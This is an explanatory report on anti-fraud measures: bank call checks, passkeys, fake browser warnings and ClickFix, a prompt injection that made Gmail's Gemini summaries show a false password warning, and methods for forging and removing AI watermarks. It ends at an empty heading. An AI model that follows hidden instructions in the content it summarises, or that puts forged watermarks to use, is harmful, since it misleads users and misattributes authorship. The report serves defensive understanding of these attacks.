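### Hanging up and ringing back

The FCC advises calling back on the number printed on a card or bank statement. This defeats a faked caller number because the new call goes to the number's real holder.

Calling the bank to check an alert only works if the customer has the right number. CommBank describes scam texts that ask the customer to ring a number given in the message. Hold music and a menu make the line sound like a bank's, so a customer who rings it may think they have checked with the bank. Looking the number up online is also risky. The FBI reports that criminals buy search advertisements that lead to fake bank websites.

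In the UK, people can ring 159 instead. Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool* explains that an automated message asks which bank the customer wants and connects them to its staff, who confirm whether the earlier call was genuine. The number is easy to remember, so the customer doesn't have to look one up during a frightening call. This reduces the effort of checking an alert in the earlier calculation. The service connects only to banks that have joined, including HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

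Calling the bank to check a request helps only if the customer is willing to do it. Lloyds describes a case in which a fake police officer told an 85-year-old customer that contacting her bank could harm an investigation. Over five months she bought gold bars eight times, spending £188,000 in total, and handed them to someone she believed was an undercover officer. A call to her bank could have exposed the fraud at any point.

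Other criminals, like Watts, tell victims that the bank is involved in the fraud, and some coach them to lie if bank staff ask about a payment. Calling the bank's real number then gives victims little protection.

### Asking the bank's app

A banking app gives customers another separate channel for checking a call. Monzo, a UK bank that operates through its app, launched Call Status in 2023. *Battling Impersonation Scams* (Burner, 2024) explains that Monzo linked its telephone system to its app so that customers can check there whether a Monzo employee is on the line. Nationwide's version also names the employee. Barclays customers can ask the caller to send a notification to their app, and CommBank's CallerCheck is similar. A criminal can't pass any of these checks by faking the number on the customer's screen.

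By March 2024, Monzo was receiving about 700 reports of suspected fraud a month through Call Status. That is 8,400 a year at one bank, more than the 7,789 cases of police and bank impersonation that UK Finance recorded across the industry in 2024, so most attempts probably fail. But people who open Call Status already have doubts, and many of them would have hung up anyway, so we can't count every report as a theft prevented.

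CommBank counted 3.8 million uses of CallerCheck in the year to June 2024 (*CBA cuts scam losses for customers*, 2024). That is too many to come only from frightened customers, which suggests that the check has become an ordinary part of a call from the bank. It probably works best when it is routine, because a caller who avoids it then stands out.

In 2024, Monzo's call status page was in the app's privacy and security section, where a customer who trusts the caller won't go looking. Starling, another UK bank, shows its notice on the home and payment screens, according to Finextra's *Starling Bank bids to curtail bank impersonation scams*. A customer about to pay a "safe account" will see that Starling isn't calling, even if they didn't think to check. The caller can still try to explain the notice away, but only while the customer is looking at it.

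Scammers could exploit these notices too. If an accomplice called the real bank posing as the customer, a badly designed app might tell the customer that they were on a call with the bank. The bank can prevent this by showing who placed the call, or by confirming only calls that it made itself.

Android phones can now verify some bank calls without the customer's help. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), when a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling, and hangs up if it isn't. The first participants were Revolut, Itaú and Nubank. The customer must have installed the bank's app and signed in to it. A criminal who calls from an ordinary mobile number and claims to be from the bank would probably get through, because the number wouldn't trigger the check.

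According to Google's announcement, the phone ends the call if the app confirms that the bank isn't calling, but according to its help page, *Protect yourself from likely scam calls*, the phone does so if the bank can't confirm that the call is genuine. Under the second rule, an outage at the bank could make phones hang up on its real fraud department. Monzo is similarly cautious when customers are offline, and advises them not to speak to anyone claiming to be from Monzo until they can check. That seems sensible, since it usually causes only a delay.

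Dutch banks attribute the 14% fall in victims to call checks and lower daily transfer limits. We can't tell from the total how much the call checks contributed.

### Codes that warn against sharing

A bank can add a warning to the text message containing the code, telling the customer not to share it with anyone, including bank staff. The customer then sees the warning at the right moment, since the criminal needs the code from that same message. But the criminal knows the warning is coming, and if he mentions it first and gives a reason to ignore it, he may seem more credible when it appears.

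Scammers have more trouble explaining away a text that states what its code does. A customer who thinks they are cancelling a payment has reason to stop if the text says the code will add their card to a new phone. Tying a code to an amount and a payee makes its purpose more specific still.

UK figures suggest that codes reduce the average loss from fraud but don't stop it. Cases of remote purchase fraud, where a criminal uses stolen card details online, by phone or by post, rose by 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million, and UK Finance reports that criminals are still persuading customers to give up codes. But the average loss per case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance partly credits to codes and related checks. This makes sense if a thief needs a new code for each purchase or wallet. The figures can't show whether the warnings make any difference.

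Android also hides one-time codes from most apps for three hours so a malicious app can't collect them. The customer can still read the codes, and so can a caller who has talked the customer into sharing their screen. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes this tactic.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password and the code with a digital signature. The customer's device stores the private key, and the bank stores the public key. At each login, the bank's website sends a new random value. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the value together with the website's address.

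Passkeys remove the weakness that the false caller exploits, which is that a one-time code works for anyone who types it in. The customer never sees a passkey's private key and so can't read it out. A fake website doesn't help the criminal either, because the device has no passkey for the fake address and the real bank would reject a signature that named that address.

Passkeys could therefore prevent many of the account takeovers in the FBI's notice, if banks stopped allowing less secure ways to access accounts. If a bank still lets people log in with a password and a texted code, the caller will ask for the code. Account recovery creates a similar problem, because banks need a way to restore access for customers who lose their phones. If a texted code is enough to register a new passkey, a criminal who gets the code can register his own. Requiring a branch visit makes this much harder,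 but it also makes recovery much harder for an honest customer who has lost a phone abroad.

A criminal who controls the customer's computer remotely can also wait for them to log in and then use the open session. Santander's app tries to prevent this on phones by blocking banking actions when it detects remote-access software.

None of these measures would have prevented the £55.5 million of losses in UK Finance's impersonation category, because those customers made the payments themselves. A passkey confirms that the right person has logged in, and Barclays' calls confirmed that Mrs Philipp wanted to make her payments, but neither check establishes whether the customer has been deceived.

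Some banks offer customers a second opinion before they send a payment. Nationwide's members can discuss a payment with trained staff by phone or in a branch, and Nationwide estimates that this prevents £300,000 in losses a month. It also promises, subject to conditions, to reimburse members who lose money after its staff tell them to go ahead. Monzo lets customers nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers. Both services involve someone who hasn't been talking to the criminal. A nominated friend may be a better safeguard than bank staff if the criminal has taught the customer to distrust the bank, though the customer might also lie to the friend.

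### What cloned voices have changed

Software can now imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. This probably matters less for fake bank calls than it seems to, because customers don't know what anyone in the fraud department sounds like, so any confident stranger can play the part. Voice cloning is more useful against someone who knows the voice, such as a parent, or against a bank that uses voice recognition to identify customers.

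UK figures show no sign so far that cloned voices are defeating banks on a large scale. Losses to telephone banking fraud, in which criminals get into accounts by phone, fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. Cases fell by 22% to 2,904. UK Finance still considers voice recognition effective, although it notes that fewer people now bank by phone. Impersonation of police and banks also declined between 2021 and 2025, while voice cloning was becoming cheap. But these figures don't separate cloned voices from real ones, so the share of fraud involving cloned voices could be growing even as the total falls.

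In CommBank's *How good are Australians at spotting an AI-powered deepfake scam?* (2026), 27% of Australians said they had witnessed a deepfake scam in the past year. These scams use AI-made imitations of real people. The figure reflects what people believe they saw, so it may include fakes they recognised at once and exclude any that fooled them completely.

Google is introducing a check that flags suspected fake calls that appear to come from saved contacts, such as friends and relatives. According to Google's *Android Security*, both people must use Google's phone app for the check to work.

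Families can also agree on a safe word, which needs no technology. In CommBank's survey, 74% of people thought they should have one and 20% had set one up. The caller should say the word first, because a frightened parent who says it first reveals it to a possible scammer.

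## False security warnings on screens and in AI assistants

A web browser draws the frame of its window, including the address bar, tabs and buttons. The website controls every pixel in the rest of the window, so it can draw a fake security warning, such as a grey box with the operating system's logo, a progress bar and a red message about 14 viruses. Browsers usually send websites the name of the visitor's operating system, so the website can match the warning to the visitor's computer.

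A web page can show a false virus warning without having access to the computer. Browsers don't let an ordinary web page search a visitor's files, so any virus that a page reports finding there is invented, and the scan's progress bar is an animation. A visitor who doesn't know this sees what looks like a message from the computer, telling them to ring a support line or install a program.

False update notices are harder to dismiss because installing updates is good advice and real programs display similar notices. The safest response is to close the page and check for updates in the computer's own settings, much as a bank customer can hang up and ring the number on their card.

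### Fake human checks

Many websites use a CAPTCHA, a puzzle or tick box meant to tell people from automated software. The tasks are often odd, such as picking out traffic lights, but visitors have learned to do them without an explanation. This makes it easier for attackers to put odd requests in a fake check. *Fake CAPTCHAs are tricking users into running malware on their own devices* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes checks that get visitors to download malicious software, switch on browser notifications or run commands. Notifications let a website put messages in the corner of the screen where the computer shows its own alerts.

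Security companies call the command trick ClickFix. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) defines it as a technique that gets people to run malicious code themselves, which bypasses traditional defences against phishing (posing as a trusted organisation to steal information or gain access). The computer receives the command from its rightful user, just as Barclays received its instructions from Mrs Philipp.

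ClickFix accounted for 47% of the cases in 2025 in which Microsoft's Defender Experts team examined how attackers first got in, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). SC Media gives 35% for phishing and describes both figures as shares of all attacks, which is probably too broad for one team's caseload. *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ReliaQuest also found ClickFix to be the leading malware delivery method, with attacks on both Windows and Mac users. Microsoft (2026) still lists it among the methods that attackers use heavily.

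Checking the website's address may not help, because attackers plant these fake checks on websites people already trust, as the title of the Hacker News article suggests. They have also used a program on the Polygon blockchain to keep changing which servers supply the fake pages, so blocking one server does little. A better rule is that a real check for human visitors has no reason to ask for anything outside the browser.

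Criminals also put human checks in front of fake login pages used for phishing. The check may work, since it can block the automated scanners that security companies use to find such pages. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft counted 11.9 million attacks using CAPTCHAs in March 2026, the most in a year, though this total covers more than ClickFix. At the end of 2025, one criminal service, Tycoon2FA, hosted more than three-quarters of the phishing sites that used such checks. Police and technology companies then disrupted the service and its share fell sharply, but Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that this kind of phishing rose again between July and September.

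### Which parts of the screen people trust

In the mid-2000s, several research teams tested whether people could tell real websites from fakes. Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), showed 20 websites to 22 university students and staff. The first 19, shown in random order, were seven real sites, nine copies of actual phishing sites, and three fakes the researchers had built using more advanced tricks. The last site triggered a browser warning about its certificate, and 15 of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading it.

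Participants knew that some of the sites were fake, yet they judged an average of only 11.6 out of 19 correctly, compared with 9.5 expected from guessing. The most successful fake fooled 20 of the 22 participants. It copied the Bank of the West home page and used an address with two v's in place of the w. Two people mentioned its animated bear, which one of them thought would take a lot of effort to copy. Another fake, which fooled 81%, surrounded a PayPal page with an imitation browser frame that included an address bar and security signs.

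Five participants never looked at the browser's frame, and they got the five lowest scores. Some of the others noticed the padlock that browsers then showed for encrypted connections, but gave more weight to padlocks inside the page, which any website can draw. Two of the fake sites displayed their own fraud or security warnings, and each fooled 32% of participants. That rate was low for this study, perhaps because both sites also asked for a lot of personal information.

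Participants also rejected legitimate pages. For example, 77% called a real page from the broker E*Trade a fake. The page had a plain design for mobile phones and was at another company's web address.

The average detection rate across the 12 fakes was 53%. *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015) found the same rate nine years later, after browsers had tried to improve their security signs. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two studies used different sites, but the results give little reason to think that people had got better at spotting fakes.

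Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, examined fake browser windows more closely. They had 27 people log in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then judge whether 12 pages were genuine. Some of the pages contained a working imitation of Internet Explorer. Its address bar showed the bank's real address, its padlock opened a fake certificate, and its fake phishing filter reported no problem with the site.

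Participants accepted the fake windows 63% of the time. The rate was the same when the fake window was the wrong colour for the computer, and most people struggled to see the mismatch even after the researchers pointed it out. Only three people rejected every fake window. Two had tried features that the imitation lacked, such as right-clicking, and the third distrusted all pop-up windows.

The study also tested a green address bar, which Internet Explorer displayed when an authority had checked the legal identity of the business behind a website. The researchers found no significant benefit, although with about nine people in each group they could have missed a modest one. The group that had read Internet Explorer's help page on these features accepted more pages as genuine, both real and fake. Several expected the browser to flag every phishing site, so they took the lack of a warning as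 a sign of safety.

### Removing the signs one at a time

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested people who weren't looking for fakes. They gave 67 customers of one bank, most of them students, five online banking tasks. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, and the rest played the role of someone else.

The bank had each customer choose a picture, which it displayed at every login. It told customers never to enter their password if the picture was missing. Over the last three tasks, the researchers first removed the padlock and the "https" that mark an encrypted connection, then removed the picture as well, and finally replaced the login page with a full-page warning. The table shows how many people entered their passwords anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers dropped anyone whose response they couldn't confirm.

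| What the researchers changed | All participants | People using their own accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed the signs of encryption | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Removed the customer's picture | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Showed a full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

The researchers replaced the picture with a fake notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" security feature. Nearly everyone accepted it, even though "maintenance" was misspelt. A criminal who can't copy a security sign may therefore only need to give an excuse for its absence.

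The picture could also do harm. One participant ignored the browser's warning because the picture appeared on the page that followed. Banks had encouraged this reasoning by telling customers that the picture meant it was safe to log in. But a fake website that passes messages between the customer and the real bank can get and display the picture.

### Why a missing sign is hard to notice

Schechter and colleagues caution against comparing the rows of the table, because everyone saw the changes in the same order and the first two may have made people suspicious by the third. That suspicion may partly explain why a warning appears to work better than removing a reassuring sign.

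Jackson and colleagues found that fake sites with lookalike addresses fooled people 48% of the time without a warning and 11% of the time with one. Nobody accepted a site that the browser had blocked outright. The participants knew they were looking for fakes, so warnings would probably help someone less if they were just trying to pay a bill.

It makes sense that warnings would work better than a missing padlock. A warning appears when there is a problem, and a full-page one interrupts whatever the person was doing. To notice a missing padlock, a person has to remember to look for one at every login, usually while thinking about something else.

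Warnings do have a similar weakness, since some of Jackson's participants trusted any page that didn't have one. But we can use the same study to estimate whether such complacency could cancel the benefit. Suppose a browser flags a share p of fake sites, and people accept 11% of those. In the worst case, they accept every fake that the browser misses. They then accept

11% × p + 100% × (1 − p)

of all fakes, compared with 48% if the browser never gave warnings. Warnings still come out ahead if the browser flags more than about 58% of fakes. People are unlikely to be so trusting in practice, so a less accurate browser could be worth having too.

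### The end of the padlock

Browser makers gradually moved from reassurance to warnings. In the Chromium Blog's *Moving Towards a More Secure Web* (2016), Google said that Chrome's neutral icon for unencrypted pages didn't reflect how insecure they were. From January 2017, Chrome would label them "not secure" if they collected passwords or card details, and Google planned to extend the label to all unencrypted pages later.

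Meanwhile, encryption became normal. According to the technology site TechSpot, only 14% of the top million websites used it in 2013, while by 2023 it covered more than 95% of pages loaded in Chrome on Windows. The two figures measure different things, but the change was clearly large. The Hong Kong security centre HKCERT quotes Google as saying that nearly all phishing sites use encryption too, and so also displayed the padlock.

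The padlock had therefore become almost useless for telling an honest site from a fraudulent one. It still correctly showed that outsiders couldn't easily read or alter the traffic, but the site receiving that traffic might belong to a criminal.

Many people thought the padlock meant more than this. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 US Chrome users for Google. Only 11% thought the icon meant just a secure connection, while 51% thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site. The researchers also showed people an unfamiliar online shop. When the address bar had a padlock, 74% said they would probably go ahead with an order, compared with 50% when there was no icon.

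About a quarter of the people in this survey who saw no padlock mentioned that it was missing, whereas nobody in the banking study brought it up as a difficulty. But the survey asked people to judge whether the shop was trustworthy, which real shopping sites don't do. The results also suggest that honest shops could lose some orders if the padlock were removed, at least until customers stopped expecting one.

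Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) that Chrome would remove the padlock icon. Chrome 117 replaced it with a sliders icon, which usually opens a settings menu, and kept the warning on unencrypted pages.

The better people respond to real security warnings, the more useful fake ones become to criminals. However, a real browser warning normally recommends leaving the page, so anyone who obeys an exact copy leaves the criminal's site unharmed. The criminal therefore has to ask for something more, such as a phone call or a download, and that request is a better clue that the warning is fake than the look of the box.

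### Areas and keys that only the system controls

One defence against fake windows is to reserve part of the screen for trusted software. The browser's frame is one such area because a website can't change the real address bar. But a website can draw a second frame inside its own area, as the fake PayPal page did.

A person can expose a fake window by trying to drag it off the page or enlarge it to fill the screen. Jackson and colleagues note that the first test always works, but that some genuine pop-ups can't be enlarged either. Neither test helps much if the person doesn't already suspect the window.

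Personalising the frame is another option, because a criminal can't copy a design he has never seen. When a web standards group discussed Jackson's study, one member, Phillip Hallam-Baker, doubted that he could mistake a browser inside a browser for a real one. Staikos (2007), who worked on a rival browser, replied that only a customisable interface could defeat the trick, unless users examined their windows carefully. He was probably right that a uniform design is easy to copy, but a personal one helps only if people notice when it is wrong. The bank's pictures were also personal to each customer, and almost everyone logged in without them.

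Reserved keys don't rely as much on people noticing something wrong. Windows can require users to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before they log in. Ordinary programs can't intercept this trusted path, so pressing the keys brings up the real login screen even if a malicious program has drawn a false one. This protects users who press the keys out of habit, even if they suspect nothing, but those without the habit may type their passwords into a false screen that doesn't prompt them to press the keys. The keys also prove only that the user has reached Windows, not that a website belongs to the user's bank.

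Reserved areas are harder to provide on phones because the screen is small and apps and videos often fill all of it. Mobile browsers tend to hide the address bar as the user scrolls down, which leaves room for a website to draw a false one. Phones usually have no windows to drag either. They do reserve some gestures, such as the swipe that returns to the home screen, so a fake virus alert can't easily trap the user. Some phones also require a double press of a side button to approve a payment. But these gestures don't show who drew the screen.

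Reserved screen areas and keys do little against ClickFix, because it gives victims a false reason to open the computer's real command window.

### False warnings inside AI summaries

Similarly, in an email program, the sender controls the message and the program controls the buttons and panels around it. An AI summary appears in one of those panels, but the model writes it from the sender's words.

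In July 2025, Marco Figueroa's *Phishing For Gemini* (2025) disclosed how a sender could exploit this in Google's Gemini assistant for Gmail. Figueroa published the finding for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for reporting flaws in AI products. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) credits the discovery to a researcher called blurrylogic.

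In the demonstration, an email contained a prompt injection in text that the recipient couldn't see but Gemini could read. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a false warning that their password had been compromised, along with a phone number to call. Models are vulnerable to such attacks because they receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text.

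The email needed no link or attachment, so spam filters had little to detect. Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, partly because the recipient must ask for a summary and then act on it. But the warning could be more persuasive than an ordinary phishing email, because many people distrust emails from strangers and this stranger's words appeared as Google's own advice. Unlike the fake browser windows in the experiments, the panel was real, so a recipient who checked that it belonged to Gmail would have become more confident in the warning.

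Google told reporters that it keeps updating its collection of malicious prompts and trains its models not to follow such instructions. It also said that Gemini removes suspicious links from summaries and asks for confirmation before certain actions, such as deleting tasks. Removing links and asking for confirmation wouldn't have stopped this attack, because it used a phone number instead of a link and left the action to the recipient. The remaining defense, training, had evidently not been enough before. Researchers first reported similar attacks in 2024, and Figueroa notes that this one still worked after Google had published countermeasures.

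Figueroa recommends removing invisible text before the model reads an email. This would stop the attack as demonstrated, and honest senders would lose little, though some newsletters hide text for harmless reasons. But a criminal could then put the instruction in visible text near the end of a very long email. People ask for summaries to avoid reading such emails, so many would never see it.

Figueroa also proposes scanning finished summaries for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. This would catch visible instructions as well as hidden ones. It would also flag a good summary of a dentist's email that asks the patient to call back, so the program would need a milder response than deleting whatever it finds.

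### Telling Gemini's own warnings from imitations

Gemini also displays genuine security warnings. Google's help page *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* explains that when Gemini detects suspicious content, it may notify the user of the security risks. Gemini then leaves out the suspicious part or declines to use any of the content. If a user asks for a summary of several emails and one is malicious, Gemini may not answer at all, so a sender could block summaries on purpose.

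Somebody who has seen Gemini give a real warning has more reason to believe a false one in the same panel. The help page advises people to heed Google's warnings in other tools such as Gmail, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a genuine one. The false password warning would have seemed like the kind of message the page advises people to heed.

A request for action, such as calling a phone number, is for now the best clue that a warning is false. According to Google, a genuine warning notifies the user of risky content, and Gemini has already withheld all or part of that content, so the user doesn't need to call anyone. Someone worried about their password can ignore the number in the summary and open their Google account settings directly.

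Google could also make the difference visible, for example by reserving a banner above the summary for security warnings. Ordinary software would draw the banner, and the model would have no way to write in it. A hidden instruction could still put a false warning in the summary, but not in the banner. On its own, this would repeat the mistake of the bank's pictures, because users would have to notice that a warning in the text had no banner.

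The summary could instead attribute each security claim to its source. "Your password has been stolen" sounds like a statement from Google, whereas "The sender says your password has been stolen" makes clear that the claim comes from the sender. After the model writes the summary, the email program could check it for such claims and add the sender's name to any that lack it. This check would miss some cleverly worded warnings, but a mistaken label on an honest email would do little harm, because a recipient whose bank really had written about a stolen password would still get the message and could ring the bank to check.

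## Forged watermarks and content credentials

An email program can add the sender's name to a claim because it has a record of who sent the message. Text and pictures usually lose that information when people copy them around the web, so AI companies and camera makers have begun putting marks of origin in the material itself. A mark can warn people that an AI model made a picture, or reassure them that a camera took it.

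EU law has required AI providers to mark generated content since 2 August 2026, with extra time for older models. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to mark it. The code accepts watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the content, and commits signatories to provide ways to detect them.

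An attacker can remove a mark or forge one. A student who removes the mark from a chatbot's essay hides where it came from. Someone who forges the chatbot's mark on a racist pamphlet makes it look as though the chatbot wrote it, and the chatbot's maker gets the blame. A forger can also use a camera's mark to pass off a fake photograph as an original. Forging an AI company's mark on a genuine photograph could give anyone embarrassed by the picture an excuse to call it fake.

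### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a pattern in a language model's choice of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, software turns the previous one into a number and uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. If "big" and "large" fit equally well and only "large" is green, the model will probably write "large". If only one word makes sense, the model writes it even if it is red.

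A detector that can recreate the lists counts the green tokens in a text and calculates a score:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of those that are green, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Someone who knows nothing about the lists will use about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually varies from γT by chance.

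Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each token, and the detector finds 90 green tokens. Chance would give about 50, with a standard deviation of 6.1, so the z-score is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. Here, 75 green tokens would be enough to exceed it.

A high score all but rules out coincidence, but it doesn't prove that the marked model wrote the text. Somebody else may have learned which words tend to be green, or altered a text that the model wrote.

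### Learning to write in green

A forger doesn't need to know the lists exactly, because raising the share of green tokens from 25% to 37.5% passes the threshold in the example. In a text of 450 tokens, about 33% is enough.

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* that an outsider could cheaply learn to forge a watermark. They collected 30,000 answers from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. They compared these with an unmarked model's answers to find tokens that appeared unusually often after particular words, then made their own model favour those tokens. More than 80% of the resulting texts were of good quality and passed as watermarked, under a detector set to flag only one in 1,000 ordinary texts. The watermark was an improved green-list scheme that other researchers had thought safe from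 forgery.

The forgeries worked just as well on harmful subjects. One victim model refused every harmful question in the test, while the attackers' model refused only 4% and its answers carried the victim's watermark.

The attack also made removal easier. Paraphrasing software had almost never erased this mark from long texts, but it succeeded more than 80% of the time once it could avoid tokens that were probably green. Designers had seen a trade-off between preventing forgery and preventing removal. If each list of green tokens depends on more of the preceding words, the lists are harder for outsiders to learn, but each edit disturbs more of the pattern. A scheme built this way reduced the success rate of forgeries to between 54% and 77%, which is still far too high for a mark that might be used to assign blame.

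These forgeries were much stronger than earlier ones, such as those in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). In that study, researchers trained a model on a watermarked model's answers and then asked it harmful questions. A typical harmful answer scored as high as the top 0.2% of unwatermarked texts, which looks suspicious but would fall short of the threshold of 4.

Model owners may be able to expose forgeries of this kind. In *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found that every forgery method then available that learned from samples left statistical traces in its texts, and they built reliable tests for these traces. One likely reason for the traces is that a forger learns some lists better than others, so the green tokens in the forged text are unevenly spread. A company could use such a test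 to defend itself against a false accusation, at least until forgers learn to hide the traces.

Newer attacks need less knowledge of the watermarking scheme. *DITTO* (2025) trains a model on the victim model's watermarked output, so it learns the watermark along with the style. *RLSpoofer* (2026) learns from a limited number of human texts paired with watermarked rewrites. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) uses 10,000 watermarked texts and describes this as fewer than earlier attacks required, though Jovanović and colleagues had already found that about 10,000 queries worked nearly as well as 30,000. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* (2025) proposes a defence intended to resist both removal and forgery.

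### Keeping the mark and changing the meaning

The simplest way to misuse a watermark requires no knowledge of the lists. Suppose a chatbot writes the 200-token text in the example, including advice to take 5 mg of a medicine. Someone could change the 5 to 50 and post the text as the chatbot's advice.

Changing one token can lower the green count by at most two, because it affects the token's own colour and the list for the next token. The count falls from 90 to 88 at worst, and z is still about 6.2. The forger could change seven tokens, enough to reverse the meaning of a page, and still pass the threshold of 4 even if every change lowered the count by two.

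Removing the mark takes many more edits. If someone changed 50 tokens, spread evenly and chosen without regard to colour, about half the text would return to the chance rate of green tokens. The green count would fall to around 70 and z to about 3.3.

Making a watermark harder to remove therefore makes this kind of misuse easier. A summary on AIhub by the researchers who studied the problem lists robustness to editing among the common design choices that attackers can exploit. A company could hide a digital signature in the word choices, which would stop outsiders from learning to write new marked texts. But a signature that survived small edits would also survive a change from 5 mg to 50 mg, while an honest editor could destroy a more fragile one by correcting a comma.

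The same problem limits what a genuine mark can prove. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the watermark in its Claude models can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point, and can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. If a person writes a defamatory article and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries the mark.

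### Who should have the detector

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It uses a secret key and the last few words to make choices that a random number would otherwise have made. It therefore has no fixed preference for one list of words, and over many different passages the model uses each word about as often as it would without the watermark. The forgeries described above, on open models such as Llama, therefore don't show that anyone can forge Claude's watermark. But repeating the same preceding words can still reveal a consistent preference, so an attacker may be able to learn the watermark.

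Outsiders have had trouble establishing even whether a watermark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, repeatedly asked Claude to copy a short passage and finish it with one of four words. If the text is watermarked, changing the preceding words should shift the choice. Ten versions of the test found no such shift in Claude Fable, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a large shift, but Fable had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were unevenly spread, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model without a watermark showed an equally large shift in a similar test. The best evidence came later, when one of two other Claude models began to show the same pattern after Anthropic had listed it as watermarked.

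Keeping the watermark pattern secret makes it harder to steal, but people then have to take Anthropic's word on whether a text carries it. Anthropic holds the key needed to check the mark, and it would have an interest in the result if somebody published a dangerous text with Claude's mark on it. The Next Web (2026) noted in August that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates.

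Opening the detector to everyone would help both readers and forgers. When Jovanović and colleagues chose the best of five forgeries for each prompt, as an attacker with access to a detector could do, their success rate rose to almost 100%. In October 2026, Google opened a platform for checking SynthID marks to the public (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It covers content from four companies and bars bulk queries (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). The bulk-query ban should hinder anyone trying to work out a pattern through thousands of checks, but it is unlikely to stop a forger who needs only five per prompt.

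OpenAI has been more cautious with its own text watermark, textGrain, and is limiting the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. It cites missed marks and false positives as the reason. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of one false positive in 100, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed.

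A 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about ten of every 1,000 human-written essays. Lowering a detector's threshold helps it catch more genuine watermarks but also makes them easier to forge. In the green-list example, a 1% rate corresponds to a threshold of about 2.3 instead of 4, so a 200-token text needs only 65 green tokens to pass instead of 75.

### Moving a mark between pictures

Pictures are altered more heavily than text. Google DeepMind designed SynthID's image watermark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots, according to Rijo's *Explaining SynthID* (2026). This durability is useful when people share a picture widely, but attackers have found ways to transfer some image watermarks to pictures that the watermarked model didn't generate.

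Watermarks that add the same pattern to every picture are the easiest to transfer. *MetaSeal* (2025) explains that an attacker with marked and unmarked versions of several pictures can average the differences to estimate the pattern, then add it to another picture. Another attack makes tiny changes to an unmarked picture until the detector reports a watermark.

Some marks are harder to isolate because they depend on how the picture was made. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually refine it into a picture. The company can hide its mark in the starting noise, and its detector recovers the mark by working backwards from the finished picture. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) reviews work by Müller and colleagues showing that an attacker can recover much of the noise with a different model. The attacker can then use it to generate a new picture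 of anything, or adjust an existing photograph until it appears to contain the mark. According to *SemBind* (2026), this takes just one marked picture and doesn't require the company's secret key.

*Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) describes an attack that also needs only one marked picture. It uses a model trained on artificially altered ordinary images, without any real watermarks. The attack can either remove the watermark from a picture or copy it onto another. As with text, removal and forgery rely on much the same knowledge.

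One defence is to make the mark depend on what the picture shows. *SemBind* links the mark to the picture's meaning, so a mark taken from a picture of a kitten should fail on a picture of a riot. It will presumably work less well if the forger starts from a marked picture of a peaceful crowd. *MetaSeal* ties the mark cryptographically to the individual image's content. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) instead has the company examine the recovered noise for distortions that suggest a forgery. This could help the company disown a fake, but the check relies on full knowledge of the company's model, so an outsider couldn't easily repeat it.

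Regulators are beginning to treat resistance to forgery as part of a watermark's quality. A study for the European Commission (2026) defines reliability to include how hard a mark is to learn and forge, and counts resistance to editing separately, as robustness. A single score for how well a mark survives would hide the conflict between resistance to forgery and resistance to editing.

### Signed content credentials

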